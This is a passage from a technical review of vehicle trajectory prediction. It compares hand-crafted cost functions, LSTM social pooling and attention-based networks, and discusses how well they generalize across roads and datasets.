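An example with two cars shows how λ affects the prediction. Suppose the HMMs assign a cost of 1 to one car changing lanes and 2 to it keeping its lane, which makes the lane change about 2.7 times as likely under the HMMs alone. The closest distance between the cars will be 1 m if the car changes lanes and 10 m if it keeps its lane. If we count the pair once and leave out the ego vehicle, the total costs are 1 + λ for changing lanes and 2 + λ/10 for keeping the lane. These are equal when λ is about 1.1, and a larger λ favors keeping the lane.

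| λ | Cost of changing lanes | Cost of keeping the lane | Prediction | Implied probability of a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Change | 73% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Change | 52% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | Keep | 31% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | Keep | 3% |

The last column treats the energy as a negative log-probability, as is usual for models of this type. Deo and colleagues' program passes on only the lowest-energy combination, so at λ = 2 a planner would receive the prediction that the car will keep its lane but not the alternative, which has a probability of almost a third.

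The best value of λ also depends on the camera's frame rate. An HMM's log-likelihood adds up over all the measurements in a track. At 30 frames a second instead of the test car's 15, the same three seconds of driving would contain twice as many measurements, and the difference between the two HMM costs would grow from 1 to roughly 2, while the distances would stay the same. The prediction would then flip at a λ of about 2.2, so a weight tuned on one car could be badly wrong on another even in identical traffic.

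### Related designs

Deo and colleagues describe two earlier systems built on the same idea. Käfer and colleagues (2010) assigned maneuvers jointly to two vehicles approaching an intersection and penalized combinations that would lead to near collisions. Lawitzky and colleagues (2013) extended this to several vehicles on a highway. They took the predicted paths as given and reported results only from simulation, so their results omit the errors a real system makes in measuring vehicles' positions and predicting their paths. In both designs, safe combinations of paths always rank above hazardous ones.

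A distance penalty represents only one way drivers influence each other. It doesn't account for a driver speeding up to close a gap or slowing down to let somebody in. *A Combined Model- and Learning-Based Framework for Interaction-Aware Maneuver Prediction* (Bahram, Hubmann and colleagues, 2016) represents more of this influence by simulating the drivers' decisions. Its program uses an idea from game theory to estimate what each driver intends to do, given what the others are likely to do, and repeats this across the scene. It then passes the estimated intentions to a Bayesian network trained on examples to classify maneuvers.

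If engineers write the interaction by hand, the classifier needs fewer inputs and so less data. To learn interaction from raw positions, it would need examples of a huge number of arrangements of vehicles. In tests in real highway traffic, Bahram and colleagues' method recognized maneuvers earlier and more precisely than competing methods.

Engineers still design such functions. *Improved Vehicle Maneuver Prediction using Game Theoretic priors* (2025) scores joint movements of the vehicles with

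C = w₁R_c + w₂R_s + w₃R_o + w₄R_f

Here a higher score is better. R_c is −1 for a collision, and R_s is −1 if the vehicles' safety envelopes overlap. Each envelope is a box 1.25 times as long and wide as the vehicle. R_o is −1 if a vehicle enters the wrong lane or hits the curb, and R_f rewards a higher average speed. The program adds up the scores over the next 5 seconds in 100 steps, discounting later steps.

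These terms are easy to interpret and to criticize. The envelopes of two 4.5 m cars in a line overlap when the gap between their bumpers is less than about 1.1 m. Drivers in a tight queue often leave less than that, and the formula scores this as undesirable. It also scores gaps of 1.2 m and 12 m the same.

### The driver who does not avoid a collision

Deo and colleagues justify their energy function on the grounds that drivers tend to choose paths with a low risk of collision. Nearly all drivers do so nearly all the time, which is why the function improves average accuracy. But the assumption is false for a driver who has not seen the other vehicle, as is often the case in crashes.

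Suppose that the driver in the two-car example is looking at a phone and has begun to drift toward the occupied lane. The HMMs detect the sideways movement and favor a lane change. The energy function then penalizes the lane change because it would lead to a collision, which lowers its probability from 73% to 3% when λ = 5. The penalty would double if the paths came within half a metre of each other, so the model assigns lower probabilities to more direct collisions.

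The term for the ego vehicle has the same effect. It penalizes any prediction in which another car comes close to the ego vehicle, so the system is slowest to predict a cut-in when the ego vehicle is in the way.

The warning would probably still come, but late, because evidence of a lane change builds up as the car keeps drifting. At λ = 5, the prediction changes only when the difference between the HMM costs exceeds 4.5, at which point a lane change is 90 times as likely as keeping the lane, according to the HMMs. Without the energy function, the prediction changes as soon as a lane change is more likely than keeping the lane. On a freeway, the planner may have needed the time between those two moments to brake.

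Cross-validation does not correct this, because ordinary recordings contain many thousands of avoided collisions and almost no crashes, so a λ that heavily discounts crashes barely lowers measured accuracy. Lowering λ is not a good solution either, because the system would then predict collisions that attentive drivers are about to avoid, and the ego vehicle would brake in response.

A better approach allows for both kinds of driver. If 5% of drivers are not paying attention, and the HMMs alone describe their behavior, the probability of a lane change at λ = 5 is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 73%, or about 6%. That is twice the original figure and may be enough for the planner to leave more room. The model could also raise the 5% share for a driver who continues toward an occupied lane, since an attentive driver would have stopped. But engineers would have to choose the starting share, like the likelihood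 of a catch-all maneuver class, with little data on the cases that matter.

The 2025 design extends this assumption to traffic rules. Its penalty for entering the wrong lane lowers the predicted probability of a wrong-way driver, even though that is a hazard the ego vehicle needs to anticipate. The same penalties would be sensible in a planner, which chooses what the ego vehicle should do, but a predictor has to describe what other drivers will do, including their mistakes.

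### Do cost functions carry over to new traffic?

Deo and Trivedi claim that cost functions need no training data and can generalize to new configurations, which is true of the interaction term itself. The distance between two paths is defined for any number of vehicles in any positions, and an additional truck just adds terms to the sum. The program that moved the overtaking car from the left to the right did not need a recording of cars in those positions. A network that learns interaction from examples is not guaranteed to generalize in this way.

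But both systems that Deo and Trivedi cite for this point, one by Bahram and colleagues and the other by Deo and colleagues, include parts fitted to data. The first has a trained classifier. The second has HMMs and path models trained on freeway recordings, and a λ chosen from the same data. If the path model predicts the wrong path on an unfamiliar road, the distances will also be wrong, and the energy function may reject the correct maneuver because of a near miss that would never have happened.

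Some experimental evidence supports using explicit formulas in unfamiliar places. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to write and repeatedly improve prediction rules in the form of short programs. The rules were developed on ETH-UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings, and tested on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which was not used to develop them. There they predicted more accurately than every neural network in the comparison, all of which had been trained on ETH-UCY. They also beat older hand-written rules, so explicitness alone does not explain the result. The result only partly supports the claim about cars, because pedestrians do not follow lanes and an automated search against recorded data shaped the winning rules.

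A formula that can be applied everywhere may still describe drivers badly. The penalty 1/d depends only on distance, not on how fast one car approaches the other or who has the right of way. Two cars driving side by side in lanes 3.7 m wide incur a penalty of 0.27λ for as long as they stay there, while a car following another at 10 m incurs only 0.1λ. On the recorded freeways, the HMM terms could make up for some of this. In a city where motorcyclists ride between lines of cars, a rider passes within about 1.9 m of the cars' centers on both sides, for a total penalty of more than λ. Waiting 8 m behind a car incurs only 0.125λ. The energy function therefore favors the prediction that the rider will wait, although local riders hardly ever do.

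A missing term can make a cost function less accurate even on a familiar road. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) fitted cost functions to 100 leftward lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on 53 more. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights under which the recorded driving would have been the best choice. Adding a courtesy term, which penalizes inconveniencing the other driver, made the function reproduce human driving more accurately. Without that term, the function would have predicted drivers who push in more than real ones do. The importance of courtesy presumably varies between places, so the weight fitted in California may not suit another country.

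Weights are also hard to set by hand. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) kept the prediction module the same and compared weights tuned by a human expert with weights learned from recorded driving. The learned weights were significantly better at evaluating candidate behaviors and led to more human-like choices. Two different learning methods gave similar results, which suggests that the advantage came more from the data than from the details of the method. The experiment concerned the ego vehicle's plans, but a cost function for other drivers has the same kind of weights. Learning them removes much of the guesswork but makes the function depend on training data, which hand-crafting was supposed to avoid.

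No single set of weights fits every driver. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, point out that most traditional inverse reinforcement learning assumes one cost function behind all the behavior in a dataset. They instead learned a distribution of cost functions, which described varied driving better. The driving styles it identified also matched how participants in a user study interpreted them. In the two-car example, a bold driver with a λ of 0.5 changes lanes and a cautious one with a λ of 2 does not, so a model with one λ for both is wrong about one of them. A model tuned where most drivers are cautious will be wrong more often where most are bold.

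The cost function can also choose only among the candidates it receives. In Deo and colleagues' system, these are the few most likely of ten freeway maneuvers, so the energy function never scores a U-turn. If the HMMs leave the correct maneuver off the short list, even a perfect cost function cannot restore it. Engineers could replace the named maneuvers with a wide range of possible movements, but with five levels of acceleration and five steering angles available each second, one car has almost 10 million possible paths over 5 seconds, before the program considers any other vehicle. Those paths would include a U-turn, but a cost function that penalizes entering the wrong lane would still rank it low.

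## LSTM networks and social pooling: what their structure implies

In a hand-crafted model, the engineer who writes the cost function decides how the distance between two cars affects the forecast. In a learned interaction model, engineers choose only the structure of a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights until the forecasts match recorded traffic as closely as possible. The structure determines what information can affect the forecast and which weights the recordings can train.

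### From a track to a state vector

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a track one position at a time. It keeps two lists of numbers, a memory c and an output h, and updates both at every time step. Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Prediction of Vehicle Trajectory via LSTM Encoder-Decoder Architecture*, give the equations. First the network computes three gates from the new input u and its own previous output:

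f_t = σ(W_uf u_t + W_hf h_t₋₁ + b_f)

The gates i_t and o_t have the same form but their own weights W and constants b. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Then the network updates the memory and the output:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_t₋₁ + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_uc u_t + W_hc h_t₋₁ + b_c)

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The gate f controls how much of the old memory remains, i how much new information enters, and o how much of the memory goes into the output. If f stayed at 0.9, information from 15 steps earlier would keep 21% of its original weight, compared with 0.003% if f stayed at 0.5. In practice the gates vary with the input, so the memory of steady cruising can fade quickly once a car starts to brake.

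After the last observed position, h is a fixed-length summary of the track, called the state vector. Deo and Trivedi use 64 numbers to summarize 3 seconds of driving, sampled five times a second. Engineers do not assign meanings to these numbers, whereas the classes of an HMM have names.

An LSTM that produces such a summary is an encoder. A second LSTM, the decoder, starts from the summary and generates the future path step by step. Park and colleagues' decoder assigns a probability to each of 756 rectangles of road in front of the ego vehicle, then uses the chosen rectangle as its next input. Because one early mistake would affect every later step, the program keeps the ten most probable paths at each step. The only inputs are the movements of the predicted vehicle and the ego vehicle, so a third car has no effect on the forecast.

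### Adding the neighbors

The number of neighbors changes all the time, but a network layer needs an input of fixed size. *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs* (2018) solves this with fixed slots, feeding one LSTM the positions of the predicted vehicle and six adjacent ones. Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, had introduced a more flexible solution for pedestrians, called social pooling. Every person has an LSTM, and all the LSTMs have the same weights. The program centers a square grid on person i and adds each neighbor's state vector to the cell where that neighbor is:

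H_i(m, n) = Σ_j 1_mn[x_j − x_i, y_j − y_i] h_j

The term 1_mn equals 1 if neighbor j is in cell (m, n) and 0 otherwise. Another layer of weights condenses the filled grid, called the social tensor, into a shorter list, which becomes part of person i's input at the next time step. The program repeats this throughout the forecast, using predicted positions once the observed ones run out. One person's predicted sidestep can therefore affect someone else's next predicted step.

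In tests on pedestrian recordings, an LSTM without pooling had an average error 13% higher than the Social Force model, a hand-crafted model that moves people by attractive and repulsive forces. With pooling, its error was 31% lower than the Social Force model's. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbors' positions did almost as well, so knowing how the neighbors had been moving added little. Alahi and colleagues also chose the network's settings using simulated crowds that followed a social force model, so a hand-crafted model influenced the learned one.

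### A grid made of lanes

Deo and Trivedi adapted the grid to freeways. It has three columns, one for the predicted vehicle's lane and one for the lane on each side. Its 13 rows are 15 feet (4.6 m) apart, about the length of a car. The predicted vehicle is in the middle row, so the grid extends 90 feet (27 m) in each direction. The same encoder produces a state vector of 64 numbers for every vehicle, and the program places each neighbor's vector in the cell that matches its position. The grid therefore holds 13 × 3 × 64 = 2,496 numbers, most of them zero in light traffic.

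Two convolutional layers and a max-pooling layer, explained below, condense the grid. The program joins the result to a 32-number summary of the predicted vehicle's motion and passes them to the decoder. The program measures positions along and across the freeway, so bends in the road make no difference.

This program pools only once, at the moment of prediction, which saves computation. *Traffic Agent Trajectory Prediction Using Social Convolution and Attention Mechanism* (2020) describes the computation required as a drawback of pooling at every step. But with only one pooling step, the decoder has no forecast of what the neighbors will do next, so it can only reproduce how similar scenes usually continued in the recordings.

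### A cell that was empty throughout training

The layer that Alahi and colleagues apply to the social tensor has separate weights for each cell. Deo and Trivedi argue that such a layer learns nothing about a cell that was always empty in training, even if neighboring cells were often occupied.

A grid with four cells, all in the lane ahead, shows why. At most one cell contains a car, and a cell's value x is 1 if its car is braking hard and 0 otherwise. The network predicts how hard the driver behind will brake as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. After each example, the training algorithm changes the weight w_k in proportion to

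(prediction error) × x_k

so a weight changes only when its own cell has a value other than zero. If the recordings never include a braking car in cell 3, w₃ keeps its random starting value, say −0.5, however many examples there are of cells 2 and 4. When a braking car does appear in cell 3, the network predicts that the driver behind it will speed up.

A convolutional layer instead applies one small filter, with the same weights, at every position in the grid. Max-pooling then keeps the largest result from each group of adjacent positions. In the example, the filter can pass on each cell's value unchanged. Max-pooling keeps the larger value from cells 1 and 2 and the larger from cells 3 and 4, and the last layer has one weight for each pair.

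| Cell with the braking car | True deceleration of the driver behind (m/s²) | Prediction with separate weights | Prediction with a shared filter and max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 (empty in training) | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight for the first pair settles at 3.5 if cells 1 and 2 are equally common in training. The weight for the second pair depends on cell 4 alone. The prediction for cell 3 is therefore half the true value, but the network still predicts braking. Deo and Trivedi tested their argument on real data by emptying alternate cells, and the shared filters lost less accuracy than the separate weights.

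With max-pooling, the network in the example can no longer distinguish cell 1 from cell 2. *A Multi-Modal States based Vehicle Descriptor and Dilated Convolutional Social Pooling* (2020) dropped max-pooling because it loses the exact positions of nearby vehicles. Max-pooling also helps only when at least one of the pooled cells was occupied during training. If cells 3 and 4 had both been empty throughout training, the weight for that pair would have kept its starting value too.

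Shared filters do not help with new behavior. If each cell had a second value, equal to 1 when its car is driving the wrong way, that value would be 0 in every cell of ordinary recordings. Its weight would therefore never change during training, and sharing that weight across the grid would make no difference. A real LSTM reserves no entry of the state vector for wrong-way driving. A wrong-way car produces some combination of the same 64 numbers, and the later layers process it like any other. The forecast may be reasonable if that combination resembles a familiar one, such as that of a car braking hard, but training does nothing to ensure this.

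### The decoder and its list of maneuvers

The decoder of Deo and Trivedi forecasts a separate path for each maneuver class m and combines them:

P(**Y** | **X**) = Σ_m P(**Y** | m, **X**) P(m | **X**)

There are six classes because the driver can keep the lane, change to the left or change to the right, and in each case can drive normally or brake. For each class, the decoder outputs a bell curve over the vehicle's position at every future time step. One output layer gives the probabilities of the three lane choices, and another gives the probabilities of normal driving and braking. The program multiplies the lane and braking probabilities for each class to get P(m | **X**).

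This multiplication can assign probability to maneuvers that no driver performs. If half of all drivers behind a slow truck brake in their lane and half move left without braking, one output layer correctly learns a 50% probability of braking and the other a 50% probability of moving left. Multiplying these gives 25% to each of four combinations, including staying in the lane without braking, which would end in a collision with the truck. A single output layer with six probabilities would correct this, but more data would not.

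Ideally, training would minimize the negative logarithm of the whole sum above. But each recording shows only the maneuver that the driver actually performed, m_true, so Deo and Trivedi minimize

−log P(**Y** | m_true, **X**) − log P(m_true | **X**)

The first term trains the path for that maneuver, and the second trains the classification. A recording of a left lane change therefore provides no example of the path for a right lane change, and rare maneuvers have few examples, as in the HMMs.

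This learned model also contains a hand-written list of maneuvers, with arbitrary boundaries chosen by its designers. A car counts as changing lanes from 4 seconds before it crosses the line until 4 seconds after. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds is below 0.8 times its present speed. A driver who slows from 30 to 20 m/s over 4 seconds and then holds that speed for another second averages exactly 24 m/s, which is 0.8 times the starting speed, so the program labels this normal driving.

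The maneuver list has no class for a U-turn and no catch-all class, so the decoder mislabels U-turns for the same reason that HMMs with a closed list do. *Traffic Agent Trajectory Prediction Using Social Convolution and Attention Mechanism* also criticizes the design because misidentifying the maneuver greatly affects the predicted path.

### Information that the grid leaves out

Vehicles outside the grid have no effect on the forecast. If a car doing 30 m/s is 40 m behind a truck doing 20 m/s, the truck is beyond the 27 m limit. It enters the grid only after about 1.3 seconds, and an attentive driver may have started to brake or change lanes by then. This matters less in congestion, where the car ahead is usually well within 27 m, than in freely flowing traffic, which is faster and more spread out.

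The columns also represent parallel lanes, so a car approaching an intersection from the side does not belong in any of them. A cell as long as a car can contain two motorcycles, but its 64 numbers cannot describe them separately. The encoder receives only positions, so a truck and a motorcycle that have moved in the same way get the same state vector, even though a motorcycle can use gaps that a truck cannot. *TraPHic* (Chandra, 2019) reported that earlier methods did not work well in dense traffic with many kinds of road user, and that researchers had tested many of them on sparser traffic such as the NGSIM recordings.

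Deo and Trivedi also acknowledge that their network is limited because it uses no map or camera images. It cannot account for a red light or a lane that ends in 200 m, and it can detect a planned lane change only once the car's movement shows it. They suggest adding turn signals and brake lights later.

### What training does not enforce

Because the loss is an average over all training examples, rare events have little influence on it. If one example in 1,000 contains a sudden cut-in, and the network raises its probability for that maneuver from 1% to 50%, the loss on that example falls by ln 50, or 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.0039. The average would fall about as much if the network assigned 0.4% more probability to the true path in every ordinary example, although the better forecast of the cut-in matters far more for safety.

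The loss also has no separate penalty for physically impossible paths. The decoder outputs a position for each time step, and no equation limits the acceleration these positions imply. At five positions a second, moving a single point by 10 cm changes the implied acceleration there by 2 × 0.1 / 0.2² = 5 m/s², about as much as hard braking, but hardly affects the accuracy score. The polynomial paths of Houenou and colleagues are smooth by construction, and some later networks build in equations of vehicle motion to avoid this problem.

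Predicted paths can also collide. Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, attribute this partly to training that minimizes distance errors and not collisions. When they compared pooling methods on simulated pedestrians, two had the same average error of 0.27 m, but one produced colliding forecasts in 11.7% of cases and the other in 6.4%. Social pooling with full state vectors did better on both measures, with an average error of 0.24 m and collisions in 2.2% of cases. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) still lists occasional collisions as a weakness of Social LSTM.

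Nothing makes Deo and Trivedi's network less confident when its input is strange. With an HMM, engineers can check whether the likelihood of a track is tiny. This network computes the probability of each maneuver given the track, but not the probability of the track itself, so it gives them no comparable number to check. Every entry of its state vectors lies between −1 and 1, however extreme the input, so a car moving at twice the highest speed in the recordings may produce an ordinary-looking state vector. Training adjusts the widths of the bell curves to match the errors on recorded traffic, so they may be far too narrow for very different traffic.

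### From grids to attention

*Social GAN* (2018) removed the grid from pedestrian prediction. Its program joins each neighbor's state vector to that neighbor's relative position, passes the result through a small network shared by all neighbors, and keeps the largest value of each entry across them. This works for any number of people at any distance. In *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021), Hasan, Solernou and colleagues compared this method with both kinds of social pooling in the same freeway predictor. With maneuver classes included, the errors after 5 seconds differed by only 4 cm, so the choice of pooling made little difference on familiar freeways.

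Most later networks use attention, which assigns each neighbor a weight that depends on the situation. For every element of the scene, such as a vehicle or a piece of lane, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they give

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

where D is the length of a key. To update one car, the network multiplies the car's query by every key to get a score for each element. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the result is the weighted sum of the values. If a slow truck ahead has a score of 3, a car alongside a score of 1 and a car far behind a score of −1, their weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. In another scene the car alongside might get the largest weight, for example because the driver has begun to change lanes.

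Graph networks are closely related. They represent road users as points and their interactions as links, and pass information along the links. Kothari and colleagues show that graph networks that forecast pedestrians' movements amount to LSTMs combined by attention. A transformer is built mainly from layers of attention and can also use attention instead of an LSTM to process the track.

Attention removes several limits of the grid. The network takes distance as a number and applies the same weights to every element, so examples of cars 30 m and 36 m ahead also train its response to a car 33 m ahead. Lanes do not have to be parallel. Pieces of the map can be elements too, so the network can relate a car to a lane that ends or curves away. The input can also include traffic lights if the data contain them.

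But attention has limits too. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of elements, so going from 50 elements to 100 raises it from 2,500 to 10,000. Yao notes that programs often have to cut complex scenes down to a fixed size, so in dense traffic some road users can again be left out. Attention also needs a lot of varied training data. Kothari and colleagues argue that including faraway pedestrians can lead a network to learn accidental correlations, and their design, which has no grid, used only the four nearest neighbors. A grid's short range gives some protection against such correlations.

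Replacing the grid does not change the loss, so rare events still have little influence on the average. It also does not lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar input. Yao's polynomial outputs keep position, speed and acceleration continuous, which prevents the 10 cm jitter described above, but a smooth path can still pass through another car.

### Leading systems in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, according to Yao, attention had become the dominant choice in prediction models. Many of these models also generate several possible futures instead of a single best path. Some use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible scene remains. Others generate movement the way a language model generates text. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo talk, Vanhoucke describes one of these, MotionLM, which treats trajectories as sentences made of short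 movements. It can generate several agents' movements together, so one car's predicted braking can influence another's next movement. Social LSTM had similar feedback between predicted paths, but Deo and Trivedi's model lost it by pooling only once.

The commercial systems have moved toward larger networks that cover more of the driving task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one part that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets complicated scenes from camera images. Waymo's slides from 2026 show both parts feeding a decoder that outputs both predictions for other agents and the ego vehicle's driving actions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a network trained end to end controls Waymo's commercial vehicles,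 as in the systems of Tesla and the British company Wayve.

Such systems can use far more information than a grid of 39 cells can hold. A camera image can show a turn signal, a police officer's gesture or a horse trailer with an open door. Vanhoucke also reports that performance improves with the size of the network and the amount of data. Larger datasets include many arrangements of vehicles that smaller ones lack. But if wrong-way drivers appear in one recording in a million, collecting ten times as much data provides ten times as many examples of them without increasing their share of the average loss.

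Engineers can give rare events more weight in training or simulate them more often. Waymo combines large-scale simulation with reinforcement learning, in which the network improves through feedback on the results of its actions. Simulation helps only to the extent that the simulated road users react realistically, and their reactions must also come from an interaction model.

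## Accuracy tests on the same roads and on other roads

Neural networks forecast more accurately than hand-crafted models on the roads where the networks' training data was recorded. On other roads their errors grow, in one test to more than three times the error of a network trained on local data, and the network that was most accurate on the original roads is often no longer the most accurate. None of these studies develops a hidden Markov model, a Bayesian network or a cost function for cars on one road and tests it on another, so they do not show whether hand-crafted models would lose less accuracy on unfamiliar roads.

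### Two Californian freeways

Deo and Trivedi compared seven predictors on the NGSIM recordings of two freeways, US 101 and I-80. Each 45-minute recording has 15-minute parts with mild, moderate and congested traffic. They held out a quarter of the vehicle tracks from each part for testing and trained on the rest.

| Predictor | RMSE at 1 s (m) | RMSE at 3 s (m) | RMSE at 5 s (m) | NLL at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
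| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| LSTM without neighbors | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| Maneuver mixtures with a cost function | 0.66 | 2.75 | 5.99 | 5.93 |
| Network that imitates drivers | 0.69 | 2.55 | 4.71 | not given |
| LSTM with fully connected social pooling | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| LSTM with convolutional social pooling | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| The same with maneuver classes | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

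The hand-crafted model in the comparison is the maneuver mixture model from the earlier freeway system by Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi. It has a statistical path model for each maneuver and an energy function that penalizes near misses. To make the comparison fair, Deo and Trivedi gave it the same six maneuver classes as their own network.

This model had a lower RMSE than the LSTM without neighbors at every time from one to five seconds. Deo and Trivedi take this as evidence that information about other vehicles helps, even in a hand-crafted form. But the models also differ in other ways, such as the separate path models for each maneuver. In earlier tests of the same system, the energy function lowered the average error after five seconds by only 2 cm, so it may not account for much of the 28 cm advantage over the LSTM.

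The LSTM did better on NLL. Its advantage of 0.94 at five seconds means that it typically gave the vehicle's true position about 2.6 times as much probability density as the hand-crafted model did. The hand-crafted model's best guess was closer to the truth, but its stated uncertainty matched its errors less well. A planner needs both a good best guess and a reliable uncertainty estimate, because the uncertainty determines how much room it leaves.

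Learned interaction made a larger difference. Adding fully connected social pooling to the LSTM lowered its RMSE at five seconds by 1.72 m, or 27%. Replacing the fully connected layer with convolutional filters lowered the error by another 0.18 m. The network that imitates drivers came close to these results, but it had an unfair advantage because it had access to the true future positions of the surrounding vehicles, which all moved as they had in the recording while it forecast one vehicle.

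### What held-out vehicles cannot show

Every test vehicle drove on the same stretch of road as the training vehicles, during the same 45 minutes and often in the same traffic jam. A wave of braking that travels back along US 101 slows a training vehicle and a test vehicle 20 m behind it at nearly the same place. A test vehicle's past track may also appear in the training data, as a neighbor in another vehicle's grid.

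The network receives positions relative to the vehicle it is predicting, so it can't memorize where the ramps are. It can still learn how drivers behaved in that morning's traffic, including how closely they followed each other and how they responded to gaps. The hand-crafted model also has fitted parts, so it benefits from the same overlap. The table therefore ranks the models on familiar freeways and doesn't measure how either family would do on a third one.

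The recordings also contain errors. *X-TRACK* (2025) describes a recurrent network with built-in equations of vehicle motion. The network outperformed all its competitors on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, but was only among the best on NGSIM. The paper attributes this to NGSIM's smaller size and its annotation errors, which produce tracks that no real car could follow. Some of the error in the table above may therefore come from the recorded positions rather than the forecasts.

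According to *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, deep learning has since become the mainstream approach and has made its largest gains in forecasts of five seconds or more. Recent tests therefore mostly compare neural networks with each other.

### A closer comparison on cyclists

The freeway test compared models with different inputs, fitted in different ways. At Delft University of Technology, Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021) removed most of these differences in *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models*. They compared how well a dynamic Bayesian network and a recurrent neural network similar to an LSTM predicted where a cyclist approaching an intersection would be one second later.

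The data consist of 51 tracks, about six minutes in total, filmed from a car driving behind a cyclist. The cyclist had instructions on whether to raise an arm and whether to turn left or go straight. No other traffic was nearby. Besides the cyclist's position, both models received the distance to the intersection, the time until the car would overtake, and an estimate of whether the cyclist's arm was up. Pool and colleagues trained both models the same way, by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a model's numbers together to improve its forecasts.

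Both models had an average error of 33 cm. The Bayesian network was more accurate than the neural network when the cyclist went straight (23 cm against 31 cm) and less accurate in turns (39 cm against 34 cm). It has one simple motion model for riding straight and one for turning left. A single turning model cannot fit both wide and tight turns well, so the network has to spread its forecast over a larger area. Its average log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed) was −0.12, against 0.81 for the neural network. As on the freeways, the hand-crafted model did worse relative to the learned one on the probabilities than on the best guess.

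Much of the hand-crafted model's earlier disadvantage came from how engineers had set its parameters. They had estimated each group separately from annotated recordings, which gave an error of 64 cm in turns and a log-likelihood of −1.53. Training the parameters together removed most of the gap without changing what the variables meant. Engineers could also skip the annotation and start this training from rough values they chose themselves, such as a cycling speed of 18 km/h. The log-likelihood was then −0.20, almost as good as when training started from the annotated estimates. The neural network also required careful setup, since its log-likelihood fell from 0.81 to −5.85 when its inputs were not rescaled.

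Pool and colleagues also tested the models on unusual behavior. They trained them only on tracks in which the cyclist behaved as expected for the situation, for example by raising an arm before turning left in front of the car, and tested them on tracks in which the cyclist did something else, such as turning without a signal. Both models gave these movements a low probability. The version of the neural network with all three cues was the best version on ordinary tracks and the worst on these. It had learned from the cues what cyclists normally do, so it was more confident in its wrong predictions when a cyclist did something else.

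The experiment was small and staged, its forecasts covered only a short time, and every test took place in the same setting as the training. But it shows that neither kind of model, hand-crafted or learned, has anything built in to handle a road user who ignores the usual signals.

### From one dataset to another

The simplest way to test a network on unfamiliar roads is to train it on one public dataset and test it on another. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) did this with three networks and three datasets. The datasets were converted to a common format with 2 seconds of history, 6 seconds to forecast and map points half a metre apart. The tests used only vehicle trajectories.

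Their main measure is minFDE over six predicted paths plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave the closest path. If that path ends 1.6 m from the true endpoint and has a probability of 30%, the score is 1.6 + 0.49, or 2.09. The results for MTR, the largest of the networks, are typical.

| Training data | Training tracks | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
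|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The figures within each column are comparable because they come from the same test scenes. On the Waymo scenes, the network trained on nuScenes scored 7.38, about three and a half times the 2.13 of the network trained on Waymo data. Accuracy fell least on nuScenes, where the network trained on Waymo data scored 3.10, compared with 2.86 for the one trained on nuScenes.

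Differences in sensors and processing could cause part of these losses. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan, using AutoBot, the smallest network, and 10,000 samples from each city. In Pittsburgh, the locally trained network scored 2.4, the one from Boston 4.1 and the one from Singapore 4.9. The Singapore network's large loss is not surprising, because traffic in Singapore drives on the left. But the Boston network also did much worse than the local one, even though both cities are in the United States and drive on the right.

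The loss in accuracy also depends on which city the network was trained in and which it is moved to. The network trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.7 in Boston, not much worse than the local network's 2.2. A developer would be wrong to assume from this that a network trained in Boston would also work well in Pittsburgh.

### What more data achieves

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, networks trained on Waymo data transferred best, but the Waymo dataset is ten times as large as Argoverse 2. To check whether size explained the result, Feng and colleagues repeated the test on AutoBot with about 30,000 samples from each dataset. Training on Waymo data still gave the lower error, so size was not the only reason for the advantage. On Argoverse 2 scenes, the error was 4.04 after training on Waymo and 4.48 after training on nuScenes. On nuScenes scenes, it was 4.42 after training on Waymo and 4.67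 after training on Argoverse 2.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to variety. The Waymo data contain about twice the share of turns. Easy cases, where a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's motion ends up less than 10 m from the truth, make up about 24% of the Waymo samples, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

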